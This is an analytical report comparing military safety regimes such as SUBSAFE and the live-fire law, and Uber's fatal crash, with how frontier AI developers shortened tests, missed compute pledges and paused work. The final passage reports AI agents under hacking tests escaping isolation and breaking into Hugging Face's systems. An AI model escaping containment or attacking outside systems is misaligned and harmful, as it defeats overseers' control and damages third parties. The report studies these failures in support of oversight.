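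A broader count suggests that missing targets is normal. According to Laird, Moldafsky told Congress that only four of 49 military aircraft types had met their goals for being ready to fly over the previous ten years. Readiness isn't the same as safety, but 49 is a much larger sample than seven. Programmes also miss cost and schedule targets. The EFV programme neglected reliability and still ended up late and unaffordable.

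A programme can also miss a target without having traded it away. The Air Force expected the F-22 to be twice as reliable as the older F-15 and cheaper, even though it added stealth, supersonic flight and integrated electronics. In 2003, the F-22 flew for half an hour between maintenance actions, while the requirement was 1.95 hours. GAO's auditors considered the expectation unrealistic, so the programme would probably have missed it even if managers had cut no reliability work.

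The most direct evidence on priorities is mixed, and doesn't show that protection against rare events is always given up first. The Osprey programme ranked both reliability and affordability below performance. The EFV programme favoured survivability over reliability, while the F-35's steering board gave up survivability to save weight.

GAO, NAVAIR and Haddon-Cave each examined particular failings and did not compare how different kinds of requirement fared. To make that comparison, a researcher could select programmes by start date, before knowing how they turned out, and record when each requirement changed. The paperwork should exist for many programmes under the old approval system, but the 2025 reforms may make newer ones harder to study.

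## What has kept safety requirements in place?

In most of the cases so far, the people responsible for cost and schedule could also remove a protection, postpone a repair or leave a hazard in place. The US Navy and Congress have each tried to take some of those decisions away from them. The Navy took away the most, through its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE.

### SUBSAFE

The nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's account. The exact cause remains unknown, but the Navy believes that at least one pipe joint failed and let seawater into the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. Ice then probably blocked the pipes that should have carried air to empty the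 ballast tanks, so the crew couldn't surface.

The submarine *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, workers checked 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the checks didn't delay the ship. They found that 14% were substandard. If the other joints were as bad, *Thresher* went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints.

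Schedule pressure didn't affect every part of the Thresher equally, so it can't be the whole explanation. According to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, investigators found that shipyards built every nuclear submarine to two levels of standards, with very exacting tolerances for the reactor plant.

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after the loss. The programme aims only to keep water out of a submarine and to let the submarine recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Diagrams mark which structures and equipment SUBSAFE covers, so a shipyard can look up whether a particular valve is included.

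Anyone who works inside the SUBSAFE boundary has to produce signed records, such as weld forms and pressure-test results. Independent reviewers check these records, and the Navy keeps them for the life of the submarine. The Navy will not certify the submarine without them, however good the work was, and a missing weld record is enough to hold up sea trials. The burden of proof therefore stays with the people who want to go to sea, whereas before *Challenger*'s last launch it fell on the engineers who wanted to stop the flight.

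Three independent parts of the Naval Sea Systems Command, the Navy's engineering organisation, share the certification decision. The programme manager manages cost, schedule and the work. A technical authority sets the requirements and approves any exception to them. A safety and quality office audits the work. Each can stop the certification until someone resolves the problem. The programme manager therefore can't act alone to lower a standard, approve an exception or declare the evidence good enough.

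The separation isn't complete. Programme managers sit on the group that approves changes to SUBSAFE policy, and the Program Executive Officer for Submarines, a procurement official, gives the final signature on a new submarine. But before signing, that official has to discuss and resolve any dissent and confirm that everyone agrees.

Auditors check each submarine's records and a sample of its installed equipment before sea trials. They also visit the organisations that do the work, including contractors, shipyards and the command's own headquarters, whether or not anything has gone wrong there.

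### What the loss record can prove

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. In the 40 years between SUBSAFE's creation and Sullivan's testimony, it lost no submarine certified under the programme. It lost one uncertified submarine, *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men, and Sullivan said the evidence indicated that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss.

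Chance is a poor explanation for the improvement. At the old rate, the Navy would have expected about 13 losses in those 40 years, and the probability of one or none would have been about 1 in 40,000. But losses were already becoming rarer before SUBSAFE, with only three of the 16 coming after 1944. At the rate of those later years, the Navy would have expected between six and seven losses, and the probability of one or none would have been about 1%.

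Even if the improvement was real, SUBSAFE may not have caused all of it. Some of the earlier submarines sank in collisions, which SUBSAFE doesn't try to prevent. According to the U.S. Navy's *USS Thresher SSN 593*, a steamer rammed *S-51* in 1925 and a Coast Guard destroyer rammed *S-4* in 1927, killing 73 men in all. Fewer collisions would improve the record even if pipe joints were no better. The Navy also changed its operating procedures after losing *Thresher*, and nuclear submarines replaced diesel ones over the same decades.

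SUBSAFE also lost no certified submarines while the programme was in poor shape, so a count of losses would have missed its decline. It had no independent safety office until September 1985, 22 years after it began. That office's audits found discrepancies, and some SUBSAFE components broke down. A senior review group then found complacency "fostered by past success" and people who had begun to treat standards as goals.

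Standards slipped in SUBSAFE much as they had at NASA, but auditors noticed before anyone died, which is better evidence for SUBSAFE's design than the loss record is. Sullivan was responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements and had reason to present it well, so his account of its failures is more believable. He didn't tell Congress how often anyone had stopped a certification, which would help show whether the power to stop one is real.

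### The live-fire law

Congress has used the law to stop managers from skipping tests. The live-fire provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, dates from October 1986. As amended through 2021, it applies to major weapons with features that protect their users in combat. Such a weapon can't go beyond low-rate initial production (the limited early batches) until testers have fired realistic munitions at it while it carried its normal fuel and explosives, and the Secretary of Defense has reported the results to Congress. The tests must also come early enough for engineers to correct the design.

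A programme manager can't make the tests easier without the approval of the Pentagon test office, which signs off on the strategy and the test plans, according to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. Only the Secretary of Defense can waive the tests, and must certify to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and explain how the department will assess the weapon instead. In wartime, the president can suspend the law that requires the tests.

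The programme keeps control of the design. Once the tests and the report are complete, production can increase whatever the results, so the F-35 programme could record a fire under the cockpit and still leave out the shut-off valve. The programme also pays for the tests from its own funds, which gives a manager who is short of money a reason to put them off. The law also allows for weapons that go into operational use before the production decision, in which case the Secretary must report to Congress on the state of the testing as soon as practicable afterwards.

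The law therefore exposes weaknesses well but is much less effective at getting anyone to fix them. Exposure still has some value, since most of what outsiders know about the F-35's missing fire protection comes from the test office's reports.

### The survivability parameter and its repeal

In 2004, the U.S. Congress tried to protect safety requirements for military systems by writing them into law. Section 141 of *Public Law 108–375* (2004), the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2005, gave the Pentagon 120 days to change its procurement rules so that the requirements documents for certain systems had to include key performance parameters for force protection and survivability. The rule covered crewed systems, and equipment meant to help people survive, if the military expected to use them in an "asymmetric threat environment", where the enemy avoids conventional battle and uses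 weapons such as roadside bombs. Systems already in low-rate production were exempt.

Under this rule, managers could no longer leave survivability off the list of protected requirements or relax it on their own. But the act didn't set a required level of survivability, so the armed services could choose one that was easy to meet.

Programmes could also choose what to count towards the survivability parameter. NDIA's *A Path Towards Cyber Resilient and Secure Systems* (2016), a defence industry paper, quotes the Pentagon's 2015 definition, which counts speed, manoeuvrability and being hard to detect as well as armour and backup components. A fighter needs speed and stealth anyway, so its programme could meet the parameter with those and still remove the fire extinguishers. The force protection requirement is harder to meet this way. DOT&E's *Force Protection and Personnel Casualties Guidance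 3.0* suggests measuring expected casualties, and tells testers to consider the crew even where the vehicle can't survive.

Congress repealed the 2004 rule in section 812 of the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019*, which became law on 13 August 2018. The rule is the seventh of 60 items listed in that section, which Wifcon's *Repeal of Certain Defense Acquisition Laws* reproduces along with the House committee's explanation. The committee called the provisions outdated and took no position on the policies behind them. It wanted the Secretary of Defense to be free to keep, revise or rescind the regulations. So Congress removed the legal protection for survivability without having to decide that survivability mattered less.

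Joint Staff officials were still using the survivability parameter in June 2021, after the law was no longer in force. By then, only the rules of the department's approval system required it, and the department decided in November 2025 to end that system. A month later Congress overhauled the requirements process for major systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Whether new crewed weapons must have a survivability parameter now depends on the rules that replace the old system.

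### Why cyber protection stayed negotiable

In 2015 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered a separate parameter for protection against cyberattack, but it was not created. The order followed a report from the Pentagon test office that testers kept finding the same "dirty dozen" vulnerabilities in almost every system. Programmes hadn't looked for these problems earlier, so they were difficult and expensive to fix by the time testers found them.

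The Joint Staff added an endorsement to the existing survivability parameter instead. In a set of Joint Staff slides, *Cyber Survivability for Future and Legacy DoD Weapon Systems*, Pitcher and Andress (2021) stated that this let the programme manager keep trading cyber protection against cost, schedule and performance. The endorsement has ten attributes, which cover preventing an attack, limiting its effects, recovering from it and adapting to new threats. The military organisation that asks for a weapon selects the attributes it considers most critical and tailors them into minimum requirements, whereas a submarine's programme manager cannot choose which pipe joints matter.

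There is a reasonable argument for this flexibility. Older systems had only one minimum requirement for cybersecurity, an official's authorisation to operate. Pitcher and Andress asked whether a weapon that complies with 90% of the security controls would survive an attack better than one that complies with 70%. They answered that it depends on which controls each one meets. Requiring every programme to reach 90% could lead engineers to fix 20 trivial faults and leave the one that lets an attacker stop the engine.

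The flexibility also lets a programme spend less on security overall. NDIA noted that the government awards contracts on technical merit, past performance and cost, and warned that without clear measures, security "will be traded away" for technical capability and a more affordable product. Six years after the Deputy Secretary's order, the 2021 slides still included a request for the department to make minimum cyber requirements binding in contracts.

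Pitcher and Andress also argued for treating cyber protection more strictly than most things a manager can trade, because one successful attack can disable every weapon with the same configuration. Buying more of them therefore doesn't help. A manager who weighs the cost of a protection against the loss of only one aircraft would badly underestimate what it is worth. The tests behind GAO's findings on vulnerable weapons were done too early to show how well the endorsement has worked.

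### How the barriers weaken

The live-fire law depends on people to review test plans and write reports. On 28 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. In his memorandum, he cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work that no law required and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Cutting 48 posts could account for only a small part of that, so most of the savings would have to come from contracts and other spending.

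The order couldn't change the live-fire law, so the office's legal duties stayed the same while its staff fell by half. By 2026 it was too early to see an effect on the weapons. On the F-35, four years passed between the decision to leave out the coolant valve and the test that set the coolant alight. Earlier signs would be fewer programmes under the office's oversight, less detailed reports and more waivers.

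Sullivan also told Congress he was concerned about staffing, and whether the Naval Sea Systems Command could keep giving submarine construction and maintenance adequate technical support and quality checks. The command had hired more than 1,000 engineers after 1998, but departures left a net gain of only 300, and orders to shrink continued. A technical authority with too few engineers may not have time to determine which exceptions it should refuse, even if it still has the power to refuse them.

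The Pentagon's November 2025 reforms also move away from SUBSAFE's separation of powers by making the experts who certify weapons answer to programme leaders.

### The case against rigid rules

Delay can lead to deaths, as in the earlier example of the model that hospitals were waiting for. If new armoured vehicles would save two soldiers a month, six months of extra testing would mean 12 more deaths. A rule that always requires the test would apply whether or not the resulting repairs would save more lives than that.

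Rules also accumulate. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary* lists the repeal or amendment of more than 100 provisions in the committee's bill to simplify procurement and remove outdated requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition Reform* quotes an industry association's claim that one of the reform bills would remove "cumbersome regulations" and encourage innovation. The association represents aerospace companies, which would benefit from lighter rules, but its complaint could still be right.

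A strict rule may also protect the wrong thing. The most exacting standards on *Thresher* applied to the reactor plant, but the Navy thinks the disaster began with a pipe joint outside it. Congress focused the 2004 survivability rule on asymmetric threats while American troops were fighting in Iraq, and the Pentagon later had to widen the survivability parameter to include cyberattacks.

SUBSAFE has partly avoided this problem because its requirements can change. The Navy amended them 37 times in the first 11 years, and later redrew the boundary when submarines became better at recovering from flooding. The requirements are rigid only for the people trying to deliver a submarine. Sullivan gave no figure for what SUBSAFE costs, so his testimony is evidence that strict requirements can last, but not that each one is worth having.

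### Conditions to check at AI companies

SUBSAFE has kept a protection in place for decades, and the live-fire law has kept tests in place. Both have a defined scope, a step that can't go ahead without evidence, a written record, and someone outside the programme who approves test plans or exceptions. Only SUBSAFE also has regular audits of the work and the power to stop after a bad result, which probably helps explain why it protects the submarine itself and not just the testing. Neither arrangement protects the staff who run it. The table lists questions based on these points that an outsider could ask a frontier developer.

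| Condition | SUBSAFE | Live-fire law | Question for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined scope | Flooding and recovery, with the covered parts marked on diagrams | Major weapons with features that protect their users | Which harm does the requirement address, which models does it cover, and what result counts as a pass? |
| No evidence, no next step | Blocks sea trials and unrestricted operation | Blocks full-rate production | Does missing evidence block internal use, public release or neither? |
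| Approval from outside the programme | The technical authority approves exceptions | The test office approves plans, and the Secretary certifies waivers to Congress | Who approves test plans and exceptions, and does that person also answer for the release date? |
| Written record | Signed records, kept for the submarine's life | Reports to Congress | Does the developer record results and exceptions, and can outsiders read them? |
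| Power to stop after a bad result | Yes, for each of three separate offices | No | Who can stop a release, and has anyone done it? |
| Regular audits of the work | Yes, including at headquarters | Not required | Who inspects safety work when nothing has gone wrong, and what have they found? |
| Protected staff and budget | No | No | Who can cut the staff, time or computing power for safety checks, and would outsiders know? |

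## What safety work have AI developers cut?

The best-documented case comes from self-driving cars. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published the findings of its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

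### One second without braking

The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system, was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next four seconds the software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path.

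The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed harder or more abrupt braking than a set limit. The system was designed to then delay braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path, and to give the operator a chance to take over. It did not warn the operator that the delay had started. After the delay, braking within Uber's limit could not prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a crash. The system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

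Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because of false alarms. This was a safety reason as well as a practical one, since a car that brakes hard for nothing can cause a crash behind it. In the 18 months before the accident, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. (Rear-end crashes are common with human drivers too, so false alarms need not explain many of these.)

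Braking as soon as the emergency began might still not have saved the woman. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could increase, and the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph without the delay, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds.

### The two layers that Uber removed

The Volvo came from the factory with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo later simulated the accident with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

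Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for switching off the factory braking system. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so each could misread the other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Both problems were real, but Uber resolved them by changing the frequency of its radars and working with Volvo on rules for priority. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, the two systems were running together. Keeping the factory braking from the start would therefore probably have delayed the project rather than ended it.

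Uber also explicitly traded protection for more testing when it cut the operators in each test car from two to one in the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash. One operator had watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop, and Uber gave both jobs to a single person. It told investigators that a new tablet had made the recording easier and that the change let it put more test cars on the road.

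On the night of the crash, the car's only operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. But it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. Uber had some warning that operators were getting distracted, because it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules in the previous year. Yet it seldom checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at them.

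Each of these decisions relied on the operator as the remaining protection. Uber turned off an automatic device and told operators to hover their hands over the steering wheel. The Pentagon's safety standard ranks such a procedure below a protective device. Uber also halved the number of people carrying it out.

Uber also cut at least one thing that had nothing to do with safety. In November 2017, shortly after reducing the number of operators in each test car from two to one, it stopped offering free rides in the cars so that it could concentrate on development. It kept some limits throughout, such as a top speed of 45 mph and a ban on testing in heavy rain.

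### Sorting the evidence on frontier developers

No one has examined a frontier developer's testing and staffing decisions in this way, so the sources vary much more in quality. An official finding comes from investigators who have seen the records. A company document is good evidence of what the company promised, but weaker evidence of what it did. Readers can check a named witness's motives and access to the facts, but they have to trust the journalist about an unnamed one.

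| What changed | How the requirement gave way | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Uber switched off the factory braking and withdrew the second operator | Removed protections | Official finding |
| OpenAI allowed days for tests that had once taken months | Shortened a test | Unnamed witnesses |
| OpenAI ran some tests for dangerous abilities only on older models | Dropped a test for newer models | Unnamed witnesses, partly supported by a company document |
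| OpenAI gave long-term safety research much less computing power than it had pledged | Postponed or broke a promise | Company document for the pledge, named and unnamed witnesses for the shortfall |
| Google and OpenAI released models without a safety report ready | Postponed or omitted a report | Public release dates |
| OpenAI allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival did | Made a threshold easier to lower | Company document |
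| Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause | Lowered a threshold | Company document |

The table has no example of formal risk acceptance. The closest case is in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), which reported that staff thought OpenAI had released its o1 model prematurely. If they were right, somebody accepted a risk over their objections, but their complaint doesn't show who decided or what that person knew.

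### Less time for testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but now had days, sometimes less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The report drew on eight unnamed sources, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). Windows Central quoted one person familiar with the testing of o3, a model that OpenAI was about to release, as saying that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster".

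OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That could be true of some tests but not others. Doing the same work in one week instead of six months would mean working 26 times as fast. A computer can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight, and more computing power speeds that up. But a biologist or a hacker looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet can't work 26 times as fast. TechBriefly also relayed that some concerns about GPT-4 had emerged only after two months of testing, so a one-week test would have missed them.

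The comparison with GPT-4 may also exaggerate the cut. GPT-4 was a large step beyond earlier models, and testers had little experience to draw on. A later model that differs less from its predecessor needs less new testing. This argument is weaker for models with new abilities, such as OpenAI's reasoning models.

The Decoder passed on two more specific criticisms from the Financial Times report, and they matter more than the number of days. The first is that OpenAI had reportedly run fine-tuning tests only on older, less capable models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on specialised material. Testers can use it to find out how much help a determined person could get from a model, for example with a biological weapon, but it takes custom data, computing power and outside experts. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave such a result for the older GPT-4o and none for newer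 models, which partly supports the unnamed sources. Automating the other tests would not fill this gap.

The second criticism is that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", which are versions of a model saved before its training is complete. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the version people eventually use is different. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Testing a checkpoint lets testers start earlier and gives engineers more time to fix what they find. But the test offers less protection the more the model changes afterwards, and only OpenAI knows how much it changed.

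In July 2026, more than a year later, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that testers were still complaining. Some said they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios didn't name these testers or say which companies they meant, so the report doesn't show that OpenAI's testing time had fallen again. If testers had been getting weeks until recently, some companies had been allowing more time than OpenAI reportedly did in 2025.

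The number of days is also a poor measure of how much testing people can do. According to Axios, outside researchers often share a single capped connection to the model and reach the cap before they have finished. At a cap of 5,000 questions a day, a tester who needs to ask a model 100,000 questions would need 20 days. In five days, the tester would cover a quarter of the questions, and doubling the cap would help as much as doubling the days. A company could therefore cut testing by lowering the cap, without changing the release date or the written test plan.

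Companies choose whether to let outsiders test unreleased models, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios under his own name that he thought this largely explained the short deadlines and limited access. It also gives testers a reason not to complain publicly, which would explain why so few of them are named. There may therefore be more complaints than reporters hear.

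Axios also reported an example of pressure on containment. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, received a request to build a harder test of whether models can exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to do this responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. One frontier developer, which he didn't name, told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save the money by removing the barrier between the model being tested and other people's computers. Canal's account is evidence that somebody at the company suggested this, but not that the company did it.

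### The 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then to this problem, over four years. Because the promise specified an amount, it is unusually useful for testing whether developers cut safety work under pressure.

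The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen unnamed sources who said the team had never received anything close to 20%. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between OpenAI's quarterly computing budgets, but the sources said managers routinely refused the team's requests. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

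Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to products. He wasn't neutral, because he had just resigned over such disagreements, but he had led the team and knew what resources it received.

The size of the shortfall depends on what the promise meant. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, and described three possibilities. The figure for what the team actually got comes from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, the subject of Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). According to Tech Brew, they reported that the team received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If the two sets of percentages refer to the same total, the comparison looks like this:

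| Reading of the pledge | Share due in the first year | Result if the team got 1% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of the four years | 20% | At least 10 times too little |
| 5% a year for four years | 5% | At least 2.5 times too little |
| 1% or 2% a year at first, and most of the total in the fourth year | 1% to 2% | On schedule |

The last reading is the only one under which OpenAI has not broken its promise, and it requires the company to provide almost all of the computing power by July 2027, for a team that no longer exists. OpenAI could also argue that other teams' safety work counts towards the total, because it originally promised the computing power to the problem rather than the team and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But nobody could check this unless OpenAI published the amounts.

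An internal power struggle is another possible cause of the shortage, besides pressure to release products. Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's problems got worse after this, and that it had lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its share. If they are right, the struggle deprived the team of computing power that it might otherwise have kept. Another source said that the shortage dated from the beginning, which would mean that OpenAI never provided the required computing power and so had none to cut later.

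OpenAI's leaders presented what followed as a change of method. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would put much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical work about future ones. This is reasonable, since theories about systems that don't exist yet may prove useless. But it made testing more important, and eleven months later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time allowed for testing.

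Kahn's sources wanted to stay anonymous partly because people leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares in the company if they criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about this term, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company would change it. The term probably kept some critics quiet while it lasted, and it makes the sources' anonymity a weaker reason to doubt them.

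### Releases without a safety report

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with each major model, describing its tests and known risks, but some have been late or missing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 in what it called an experimental release, and published a short model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

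The release and report dates are public, so nobody has to rely on a witness for them. They show when a company published its test results but not when it ran the tests, because it can finish testing before a release and write up the results later. A report that appears three weeks after a release comes too late for the public to object beforehand and can only lead to a correction. Under the live-fire law, by contrast, Congress gets the Pentagon's test results before full production begins.

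Both companies' reasons depended on how they classified the model. Developers decide what counts as experimental or frontier, so they can easily avoid a requirement without breaking it. GPT-4.1 may have added little risk beyond that of earlier models. Calling a model experimental is a weaker excuse, because the label doesn't make the model harder to misuse.

### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, within days of the Financial Times report. When Obsolete asked about the shorter tests, a spokesperson pointed to that document. Under the new version, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that the risks have really changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't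 meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were not adequate for what its models could do. Anthropic would now pause in that situation only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In exchange, it promised to disclose more by publishing safety plans and regular risk reports.

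The two companies gave similar reasons. OpenAI argued that holding back its own system may prevent little additional harm once a rival's dangerous system is available. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do useful safety research.

An invented example shows when this argument works. Suppose a careful developer's model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a serious accident over six months, and a rival's model would have a 2-in-1,000 chance with the same customers. Suppose also that the risk is proportional to the number of customers. If the careful developer pauses and all its customers switch to the rival, the risk doubles. If a quarter switch and the rest wait, the risk is halved. Pausing reduces the risk if fewer than half the customers switch, so the argument depends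 on how many would, which neither company has shown. It also leaves out the possibility that one company's pause would make it easier for others to pause.

OpenAI's clause is the narrower of the two. It takes effect only after a rival has released something dangerous, and until then the original requirements stand. Its existence doesn't show that OpenAI has relaxed anything. Anthropic's change applied at once, and its condition is hard to meet in an industry where several companies release models of similar ability within months of each other. On the other hand, a promise to pause that a company would never keep protects nobody, and Anthropic at least made the change openly. (Both companies did pause some work over safety in 2026.)

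Barkett and colleagues suggested checking whether policy changes follow new safety information or competitors' moves. Both companies cited competitors as the reason for their changes. That counts as production pressure even if their reasoning is right. The changes fit Vaughan's idea of slow, unnoticed drift less well, because both companies wrote down what they were changing and why.

### Sixteen companies and eight promises

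The cases so far concern a handful of companies, and journalists or investigators picked them because something seemed wrong. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead scored every company that had signed eight commitments on AI safety, security and public trust, which the White House negotiated in 2023. Fifteen companies signed that year, and Apple joined in 2024.

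The commitments were vague, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of them independently scored each company on each indicator, giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole group settled the rest. The researchers counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

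The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The worst results were for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this, and the average was 17%. (The study's results section gives 22.9%, but the scores of the individual companies fit 17%.)

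A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Companies have good reason to keep their security measures private, so the security scores probably understate what they do. Other scores are too generous. Companies that don't make audio or images got full marks for labelling them as AI-generated, and the researchers gave credit for good steps even where a company's other actions worked against those steps.

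The scores are weak evidence about cuts. OpenAI received credit for advancing AI safety research over a period in which it disbanded its superalignment team. The indicator measured whether a company did such research, not whether it did as much as it had promised. The study also has no earlier scores for comparison. A low score could mean that a company dropped something, never started it or never wrote about it. OpenAI's promises were unclear even to one former employee, who told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

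Differences between indicators are more useful, because they show how well companies kept safety promises compared with others made at the same time. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues noted the market clearly rewards. Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams real power, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for all the kinds of risk listed in the commitments. This fits the idea that companies keep the promises that also help them sell a product. However, 15 of the 16 described uses for which their models are unsuitable, which does less for sales, although it costs little and may help a company defend itself in court.

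### What else did the companies give up?

It is hard to tell whether safety went first, because there is little evidence of what else these companies cut. OpenAI's customers were also affected around the time of the Financial Times report. At the beginning of April 2025, Altman warned them to expect delayed releases and slow service because the company was short of computing capacity. But slow service is temporary, and a company notices it immediately and wants to fix it. Nobody outside the company notices a missing fine-tuning test unless a tester talks to a journalist, although faults that ordinary users can see do become public, as when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o later that month.

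The accounts of the superalignment team have a similar gap. Kahn's sources knew how managers treated that team's requests for computing power, but he didn't report how often managers refused other teams. If managers refused, say, 80% of requests from both the safety team and the product teams, computing power was short for everyone and safety did no worse than the rest. If they refused 80% of the safety team's requests but only 20% of the product teams', safety clearly had lower priority. OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter, so it should have the records to settle this.

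## When have AI developers given up speed for safety?

Frontier developers have also delayed products and stopped training for safety reasons. Most known examples are from 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did so at least 11 times between them.

| When (2026) | What the developer gave up | For how long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic undid part of a training run for Claude Mythos Preview | Three days of training | Warning signs in training |
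| April | Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release | Open-ended | The model's hacking ability |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments | About a month | Internal review |
| April | Anthropic stopped work on most new product features | Until early summer for most teams | Internal security assessment |
| July–August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Hugging Face incident |
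| August | OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release | About four weeks | Threshold in its safety framework |
| August | Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations and some training | Several weeks for the training | Incidents during tests |
| September | OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Containment failure |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back in mid-November | Failed internal tests |
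| By September | Meta delayed a Muse model | Unknown | Unclear |
| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model and paused general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for the training | No specific incident |

In pretraining, a model learns from huge quantities of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The tasks and simulated computers it practises on are called training environments.

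### Pauses after an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had removed their usual safeguards because it expected the isolation to hold. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI (2026), no model planned for release took part.

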